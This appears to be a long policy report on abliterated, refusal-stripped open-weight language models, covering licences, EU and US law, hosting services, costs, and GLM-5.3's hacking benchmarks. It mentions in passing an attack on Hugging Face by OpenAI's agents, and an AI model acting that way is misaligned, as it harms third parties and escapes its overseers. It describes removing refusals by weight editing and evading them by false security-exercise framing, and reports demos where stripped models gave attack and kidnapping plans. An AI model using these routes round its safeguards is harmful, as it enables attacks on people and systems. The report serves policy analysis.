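A developer can use a model's licence to forbid people from removing the model's refusals. Google's terms for Gemma 3 and earlier Gemma models incorporate a policy that bans attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters". This wording does not quite fit abliteration, which changes the model itself and leaves any separate filter alone. The same clause bans deliberately making the model break the rest of the policy, which covers many of the requests that uncensored models answer. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 more plainly forbids removing safety measures.

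Other developers impose no such condition. Zhipu's licence for GLM-5.3 lets people modify the model and distribute the result, so abliterating it does not appear to break the terms. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no rule against removing refusals, so the uncensored version of Gemma 4 E4B that had 437,000 downloads in June 2026 does not break the licence by removing them.

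Where a licence forbids the edit, the developer still has to enforce the licence. Hugging Face accepts takedown notices for intellectual property. If an uploader contests one and Hugging Face accepts the response as valid, the developer has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas. Suing an anonymous hobbyist in another country would be slow and expensive, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights.

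A company with a legal department has more reason to comply with a licence than a hobbyist does, so licences may discourage businesses from selling uncensored versions of a model without doing much to reduce the number on Hugging Face. Llama derivatives make up roughly 30% of the 10a Labs collection, so Meta evidently has not used its licence terms to remove them on a large scale.

### The EU's computing threshold

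The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it. Someone who modifies the model can become a provider too. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

Abliteration uses far less computing than that. If the modifier cannot find out how much computing the original model took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ calculations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or about 3.3 × 10²². At 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a typical 18-minute search in Young's study would use about 10¹⁸, roughly one 30,000th of the threshold. Further training on a few hundred examples would also fall far short.

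The Commission's computing threshold is meant to identify modifications that change a model substantially, which makes sense when someone adds new abilities through long training. Abliteration changes how a model handles harmful requests but takes almost no computing, so in practice it falls below the threshold. The Commission calls the threshold indicative, so it could treat a particular case differently.

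A lower threshold would not solve the problem by itself. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models mainly have to document them, respect copyright and summarise the training data. A hobbyist could do all of that and still publish a model without refusals. Only providers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce serious risks, and the Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations are in this group. For those models, the Act has more influence over the original developer, who can consider before release what will happen if someone removes the refusals.

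### What Congress saw, and the bills that followed

On 22 April 2026, researchers from NCITE, the counterterrorism centre in Omaha, let members of the US House of Representatives try abliterated models at a closed meeting. An ordinary model refused to plan an attack on that summer's celebrations of the country's 250th anniversary, while an abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. The committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reprints Politico's report of the meeting.

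The researchers returned on 1 September with seven laptops for a demonstration open to all of Congress. According to NCITE (2026), a congressional aide got a plan for a terrorist attack from the model, asked whether to carry it out, and received the reply "Yes, you should." Representative Don Bacon, whose district includes the centre, had not known that abliterated models existed.

The demonstrations showed members of Congress how readily such models comply. They were much weaker evidence of what an attacker could do, because neither account describes anyone checking whether the plans would work.

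No bill aimed specifically at uncensored models appears to have followed. The best-known proposal from the same summer, the AI Kill Switch Act, was a response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous AI system.

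The US AI Kill Switch bill would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* adds that personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt. The bill would therefore not cover a hobbyist who publishes an uncensored model. A shutdown order also works only if somebody controls the servers, and nobody can remotely switch off a copy that is already on someone's laptop.

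The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closer. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers of certain powerful models would have to let the National Security Agency (NSA) examine them before release, and again before deploying them after "substantial modifications". The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment.

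Whether abliteration counts as a substantial modification would depend on the bill's definitions and the regulations that follow. A rule based on the amount of computing used, like the EU's, would miss it, but one based on the model's behaviour could cover it. Even if it did, an anonymous producer abroad would be unlikely to send a model to the NSA. The review before the first release could matter more, because the agency could test what a model does without its refusals while the developer still controls the weights.

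*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were considering in September. The draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Blocking a model before its developer published the weights would prevent uncensored versions, but it would also deny the model to everyone else.

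Gottheimer has also proposed the China FIREWALL Act, which would ban open-weight models developed in China from government devices. It would protect government systems without affecting what the public can download.

None of these proposals had become law by late November. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that the new majority's AI policy is still unclear and that states may act faster.

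### Companies that host uncensored models

Companies that run uncensored models for customers are easier to regulate than people who publish files. The model stays on the company's servers, so a law could require the company to filter requests and answers with classifiers, check who its customers are and keep records.

Companies currently have to do little of this, as Abliteration.ai shows. The Californian start-up launched a model based on GLM-5.3 on 31 August 2026, three days after Zhipu published the weights. It advertises AI that "doesn't say no" (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). Its optional moderation layer helps a business control its employees but does little to stop a customer who intends harm. SC Media reports that the company was also working on ways to prevent violence.

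Robust identity checks, which the company lacked at launch, would suit its stated market. A security firm that tests its clients' defences can show that it is a real business, and a record of the company's customers would help investigators if one of them attacked someone. Criminals could use false documents or stolen accounts, but that would take time and increase their risk of being caught. Privacy is a more serious objection for other users, such as people writing sexual fiction or asking about a medical problem.

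These checks would matter most for the largest models. Few people have a computer that can run GLM-5.3, so many who want an uncensored version will use a hosting company. They could instead rent servers and run the model themselves, but that takes more skill and leaves a record with the servers' owner. The checks would not affect someone who uses a small model on a laptop.

### Would the models move elsewhere?

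When one site bans a kind of model, people reupload some of those models to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, changed its policy and deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people. A reporter with a list of the deleted models found that people had reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

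That is only about a tenth of the deleted models. Others may have moved to sites the reporter did not check, but this case is not evidence that everything a hub deletes quickly reappears on another large hub. The models that people saved may also have been the most popular.

Uncensored language models might move more easily, because many people already keep them on their own computers and Ollama and ModelScope offer alternatives. Weidmann was working to keep Heretic available in case hubs deleted abliterated models, according to an NPR report carried by WXXI News. As long as Heretic and the official weights are available, people can make new uncensored versions even if a hub deletes every existing one.

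Driving the models off Hugging Face would also make them harder to study. Researchers can count the models and their downloads, as described earlier, because producers use a public site and label their work. If the site used those labels to find and delete models, producers would probably stop labelling them. Researchers would then know less about how many uncensored models exist, even if the number had fallen.

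### Effects on research and defence

A complete ban would affect safety researchers, who need edited models to test defences and need the same files another team used to check its results. Large companies such as Anthropic can make their own edited models, but a student or a small security firm may depend on public copies.

A hub could restrict access without deleting anything. Hugging Face already lets producers require users to accept conditions before downloading, as with the remaining GLM-5.3 version. The hub could require this step for all uncensored models and ask users to identify themselves. A determined person could lie or get the file from someone else, so this would mainly stop casual downloads.

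Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that open models give defenders an "asymmetric advantage" because more people protect computer systems than attack them, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*. That is a reason to publish capable models, but it doesn't show that every uncensored version should be available to anyone. A single attacker can also do great damage, even when defenders far outnumber attackers.

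David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, objects that the leading closed-model companies want the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. In July 2026, in posts quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he also argued that limiting American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform would only make the United States less competitive. That is a reasonable objection to rules that restrict what American developers can release, but a weaker one to a hub's rule on uncensored versions, because the hub could apply it to models from every country.

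### What exactly would a rule forbid?

Any rule needs a way to identify the models it covers. A rule based on names such as "uncensored" would be easy to apply, but producers could change the names. It would also cover models that the label doesn't fit. One of the edited OLMo models described earlier still refused 65% of harmful requests.

A rule could instead forbid certain methods, such as editing weights to remove refusals. This would cover a producer who wants a model to stop refusing harmless questions, but not a base model that was never trained to refuse. It would also be hard to apply to further training, because a hub would have to decide whether someone who built a medical note-taking model had weakened its refusals on purpose.

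Testing what models do, as Tech Against Terrorism proposes, would avoid some of these problems, but someone would have to choose the test and the pass mark. Unaltered models could also fail, such as the official DeepSeek model that complied with 39% of Sokhansanj's requests. A rule for altered models only would not cover the DeepSeek model, even if it was more dangerous than some of the models the rule restricted.

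Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, so it could not easily test them all. It could start by testing widely downloaded uncensored models, both the originals and popular compressed copies. A few accounts receive most of the downloads, so a manageable number of tests would cover much of the demand. Producers could respond by splitting downloads among several accounts, but their models would then be harder to find.

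## How low is the barrier to running an unrestricted model?

Anyone with an ordinary laptop can download a small uncensored model and run it for free. The strongest open-weight models need a computer that costs over €10,000 to buy or about $30 an hour to rent, but a hosting company offers an uncensored version of one of them for a reported $5 per million tokens. Legal risk and lack of skill seldom prevent people from getting a model to answer, and paying more mostly gets them a more capable model.

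### Three models and what they need

Memory is the main hardware requirement. An uncensored model with 8 billion weights, the most common size, needs about 4 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per weight. A laptop with 16 gigabytes can hold that alongside its other programs. Apple launched such a laptop, a MacBook Air, at $999 in March 2025, and many people already own a similar one, so the model costs them nothing extra. A model of this size can write a convincing scam message but fails at much of what a skilled attacker does.

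A model with 27 billion weights, such as the abliterated Qwen3.8-27B that refused only 1.4% of Young's harmful requests, can fit on one consumer graphics card. Stored at 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 13.5 gigabytes. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, which leaves about 10 for the text of a long conversation. The card's launch price was $1,599 in October 2022, though shops have often charged more, and the buyer also needs a computer to put it in.

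GLM-5.3 needs far more memory. Even the smallest compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes, and the 4-bit version, at 467 gigabytes, just fits in the Apple desktop that costs a little over €10,000. For renting, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* recommends eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre cards, which cost $3.79 an hour each from the rental company Runpod, or about $30 an hour together. The article puts the weights at 306 gigabytes, but that figure matches the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. The full model's 753 billion weights would take up about 753 gigabytes at 8 bits each, which eight H200s can still hold.

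Tom's Hardware estimates that generating 100 million tokens would take 11.5 days and cost $8,422, and suggests that such sums may be the biggest obstacle for malicious users. The estimate assumes that all eight cards together produce 100 tokens a second. That is a reasonable speed for one conversation, but a server can handle many at once and produce far more text for the same rent. On these assumptions, a lone user who leaves the machine idle between questions pays about $84 per million tokens, while a hosting company with many customers pays much less.

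| Way of running the model | Memory for the weights | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, own laptop | About 4 GB | $999 for the laptop (launch price, March 2025) |
| 27 billion weights, own graphics card | About 13.5 GB | $1,599 for the card (launch price, October 2022) |
| GLM-5.3 at 4 bits, own desktop | 467 GB | A little over €10,000 (2026) |
| GLM-5.3 at 8 bits, rented cards | About 753 GB | About $30 an hour (autumn 2026) |
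| Venice Uncensored 1.1, hosted | None | $0.20 per million input tokens (early 2026) |
| Altered GLM-5.3, hosted by Abliteration.ai | None | A reported $5 per million tokens (autumn 2026) |

### Paying someone else to run it

A hosting service removes the hardware cost. Venice.ai offers 144 models through one interface, according to 10a Labs. They include mainstream models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as well as several that Venice advertises as uncensored. One of these, GLM 4.7 Flash Heretic, is a small Zhipu model that someone abliterated with Heretic. The basic uncensored model costs $0.20 per million tokens the customer sends, or roughly 750,000 English words. A customer could send it about 8 billion tokens for the price of the graphics card, although hosting companies usually charge more for the tokens a model writes. Few individuals would use that much, so the best reason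 to buy the card is privacy.

Abliteration.ai does the same for a far stronger model. Its customers reportedly pay $5 per million tokens for an altered GLM-5.3, with no identity check beyond the payment. At that price, the 100 million tokens in Tom's Hardware's example would cost $500 rather than $8,422. Customers don't have to find a server, choose a compressed copy or install anything.

The company's co-founder, whom SC Media calls Devon, says the aim is to let defenders "move as fast as possible". Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. Both could be right about different customers, and without an identity check the company cannot easily tell defenders from people who intend harm.

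A hosting company could hand criminals' requests to the police, and the payment may identify them. A criminal who fears that more than the expense will prefer to run a weaker model at home.

### Skill, time and legal risk

Heretic does most of the technical work for people who produce these models, and people who download a finished model only need to install an application and pick a file that fits their computer. Running a 753-billion-parameter model on eight rented data-centre GPUs is harder, and probably beyond most people who can follow instructions for running a model on a laptop.

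Download time also depends mostly on size. On a 100-megabit-per-second connection, a 4-gigabyte file takes about five minutes and the 467-gigabyte GLM-5.3 about ten hours. People can also edit a model themselves instead of downloading an edited one. For a model of 24 to 32 billion weights, a typical search for a direction-based edit, as in Young's study, takes 18 minutes and would cost just over a dollar at Runpod's price for an H200.

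The legal risk of running a model seems low in most places. The AI Act's duties and the US bills described earlier apply to developers, providers and operators, and a breach of a model's licence is a matter between the developer and the person who breaks the terms. None of them penalises a private person for asking an uncensored model a question at home. Acting on the answer may well be a crime, but a crime such as fraud is equally illegal without a model. Legal risk therefore matters to people who intend to act on the answers, and it matters more the likelier they think they are to be caught.

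### What it cost to strip GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues made their own abliterated copy of GLM-5.3 for Anthropic's September 2026 study. This took about 2,200 GPU-hours (hours of work by one data-centre card) and cost about $4,400, according to ITmedia's Japanese report on the study, *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. Eight cards would finish the work in about 11 and a half days.

Accounts of the study disagree on the cost. Tom's Hardware says the 2,200 GPU-hours went into Flash, the smaller model, while *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the refusals at about $1,200. One figure may be for Flash and the other for the full model. The 2,200 hours would cost $4,400 at $2 an hour, or about $8,300 at Runpod's price for H200s. A small company or a determined hobbyist could afford any of these sums, and only one producer has to pay.

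Fasano and colleagues spent far more on GLM-5.3 than the $5 or less that Arditi and colleagues needed for a 70-billion-weight model in 2024. GLM-5.3 has about 11 times as many weights, but that explains only a small part of the difference. Fasano and colleagues may also have tried many more edits or tested each one more thoroughly, so someone less careful could probably modify the model for less.

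The altered model still refused some requests. According to ITmedia, it refused about 3% of the requests in JailbreakBench, 2% of those in HarmBench and 12% of those in StrongREJECT, all of which are collections of harmful requests. This breakdown may explain why some press accounts give the remaining refusal rate as 3% and others as 6%. The JailbreakBench result alone is 3%, and the average of the three is just under 6%, which matches the rate in Tom's Hardware. Flash had a higher remaining refusal rate, at 14%.

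The edit did little damage to the model's abilities. ITmedia reports that the altered version did as well as the original on a test of scientific ability and that its scores fell by only a few percent on some of the cyber tests. Its scores may have fallen further on the others. Kumari says the altered model can still perform most of its normal tasks.

### Did hackers need an uncensored version?

GLM-5.3's own refusals may have done little to prevent hacking. The official model refuses plain requests for harmful content about as often as Anthropic's models do, according to Tom's Hardware. But Fasano and colleagues found that it engaged in harmful cyber work in 64% of tests when they falsely told it that it was in a security exercise. The rate was 92% when they supplied part of the model's reasoning, and 100% after abliteration. ITmedia points out that these are separate conditions, so the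 100% figure doesn't mean that attackers always defeat the official model's safeguards.

The security company Irregular got a similar result. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's October 2026 tests, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had already found that the safeguards in the previous version, GLM-5.2, allowed help with developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw).

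Abliterating GLM-5.3 mainly saves someone who wants to attack computer systems the trouble of deceiving the model. It makes a bigger difference to someone who asks directly for instructions that the official model usually refuses to give.

### How capable is GLM-5.3?

An unrestricted model matters more if it is good at dangerous tasks. Fasano and colleagues tested models' hacking ability on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build a complete exploit for a known flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56, or 14%. The gap could be due to chance.

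On Anthropic's other benchmark, the models tried to take full control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6. GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed every task. According to Vonk, Anthropic regards this as crossing a threshold, but four successes are weak evidence for that, since a second run might produce two or seven.

The work with human researchers is more impressive. One researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour attending to it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. The computing cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices.

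Tom's Hardware estimates that $20.40 would buy 100 to 300 million tokens of Flash. That many tokens would cost $500 to $1,500 at Abliteration.ai's reported price for the larger model, so a customer who lets a hosted model work on its own for hours could run up a noticeable bill.

Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, reports that the same attacks on safeguards failed against Claude. Nobody outside the company can try abliteration on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish the weights. Tom's Hardware also notes that closed-model companies are losing customers to cheaper open models, but says that linking this to the study is speculation.

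Other evidence supports the main claim about GLM-5.3's ability. On 17 September, 12 days before Anthropic published, CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. CAISI doesn't sell a model, but it is part of a government that sees Chinese AI as a rival. Zhipu, whose interests are opposed to Anthropic's, had delayed releasing the weights because of the model's hacking ability. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Zhipu also advertised scores for finding security flaws that were competitive with those of leading American systems.

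GLM-5.3 can build an exploit about as often as Mythos Preview, but it appears to be much further behind the best closed models at carrying out a whole attack. Irregular tested this on simulated networks, where a model had to complete several dependent steps, such as getting into a protected service and then moving between machines. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios.

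Some of GLM-5.3's success may also come from memorization. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that Irregular tested the model on finding flaws in open-source code, and that code recalled from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. A model that has memorized the fix for a flaw can appear to have discovered the flaw. Memorization could also have helped on ExploitBench, whose flaws are already known, but it is a poor explanation for the previously unknown browser flaws.

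### How far behind are the open models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in general ability. Estimates of the gap in hacking ability range from about four to seven months.

The lower and upper figures can come from the same model. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, with earlier closed models. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. In another comparison, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, a lag of seven months. AISI says the lag was six to ten months for most of 2025.

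CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the frontier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch's index of cyber ability and found that the model matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The two estimates use different tests, and a model can be closer to the frontier on one kind of task than on another.

The frontier advances unevenly, so a lag in months is a poor measure of how much weaker an open model is. AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Just after such a jump, a model four months behind may be much less capable. The gap between GLM-5.3's 3 scenarios out of 13 and Astra's 9 out of 10 is probably an example.

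AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Anthropic used the lag this way when it gave trusted organisations access to Mythos Preview, which helped them find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But developers must then fix these flaws, and many organisations install fixes late. A small firm with no access to the closed model benefits little from the lag unless its software suppliers act on its behalf.

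### Do open releases set a minimum for everyone?

Publishing a model's weights arguably sets a permanent minimum on the abilities available to everyone, because the developer cannot recall the weights and someone can cheaply remove the refusals. Safeguards on closed models then withhold only the abilities that the best uncensored model lacks. Each better open-weight model raises that minimum.

GLM-5.3 fits this account well. A company may spend years preventing its own model from writing exploits, but that work gives less protection once people can obtain another model that is nearly as good at writing them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Zhipu's announcement by warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills approach the state of the art. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using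 their most capable hacking models, whereas Zhipu's restrictions lasted two weeks.

However, "anyone" is too strong. A person with only a laptop can run a model of perhaps 8 billion weights, which falls far short of GLM-5.3. Hosting narrows that gap, but only while companies are willing to serve customers they know nothing about. If a law required identity checks, people without money or technical skill would be pushed back towards the models their own computers can run, even though GLM-5.3's weights would remain public.

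The minimum is also a level of ability, and it can become less useful to an attacker. An exploit is useless once everyone has repaired the flaw it targets, and defenders have GLM-5.3 too. An unrestricted model from 2026 may be of little help against well-maintained systems in 2029. This is less true of other harms, because software updates don't make people less susceptible to fraud, and instructions for a weapon stay accurate.

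The argument can also mislead developers who are deciding whether to publish a model. If GLM-5.3 is already available, a second open-weight model of equal ability adds little to what attackers can do, so its developer can reasonably say that withholding it would achieve nothing. That reasoning doesn't excuse the first developer to reach a new level of ability, and it applies to each subject separately. A model that is no better than GLM-5.3 at hacking but contains more knowledge of dangerous biology would still increase what attackers can do in biology.

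### What ready-made copies add

A state intelligence agency or a large criminal group does not need anyone else's uncensored model, because it can abliterate GLM-5.3 itself with a few thousand dollars and less than two weeks of computing, or write prompts that get past the refusals.

People with no technical skill gain more from ready-made copies and hosted services, but it is unclear how much they can do with an unrestricted model. The people who guided GLM-5.3 at Anthropic were security researchers who knew which target to choose and could tell whether the model was making progress, so an hour of their attention helps much more than an hour of a beginner's. A beginner would also lack the prepared target and automatic check of success that the benchmarks give the model.

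Criminals with moderate skills, who already know how to pick a victim and collect the money, may gain the most. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most of the cybercrime economy, but that a privately run model could help with many tasks at once. He imagines attackers supervising teams of AI agents that break into networks and spread through them with little human involvement. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes similar concern among security researchers about GLM-5.2, which cost roughly half as much to run as comparable closed models.

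Cheaper attacks also change which victims are worth attacking. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a one in ten chance of earning $3,000, so each attempt is worth $300 on average. A skilled criminal who has to spend a week on each attempt will look for richer targets. If a model does most of the work for $50 and the criminal spends half an hour supervising it, small firms become profitable targets. The number of victims could then rise sharply even if the number of criminals stayed the same. Anthropic's $20.40 covered only building an exploit, so the cost of a complete attack is uncertain, but it could be much higher than that and still make small firms worth attacking.

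Small firms can therefore no longer count on being too unimportant to attack. Banks and software companies already expect skilled attackers, so the main change for them is that they face more attempts and that attackers exploit newly published flaws sooner.

Very few people want to commit a mass killing, and an uncensored model doesn't obviously make more people want to. But some of those few lack the knowledge to carry one out, and a single person who gains it could kill many people. Preventing mass killing therefore leaves less room for failure than preventing fraud, so it depends heavily on obstacles that a model cannot remove, such as controls on explosives and dangerous pathogens.
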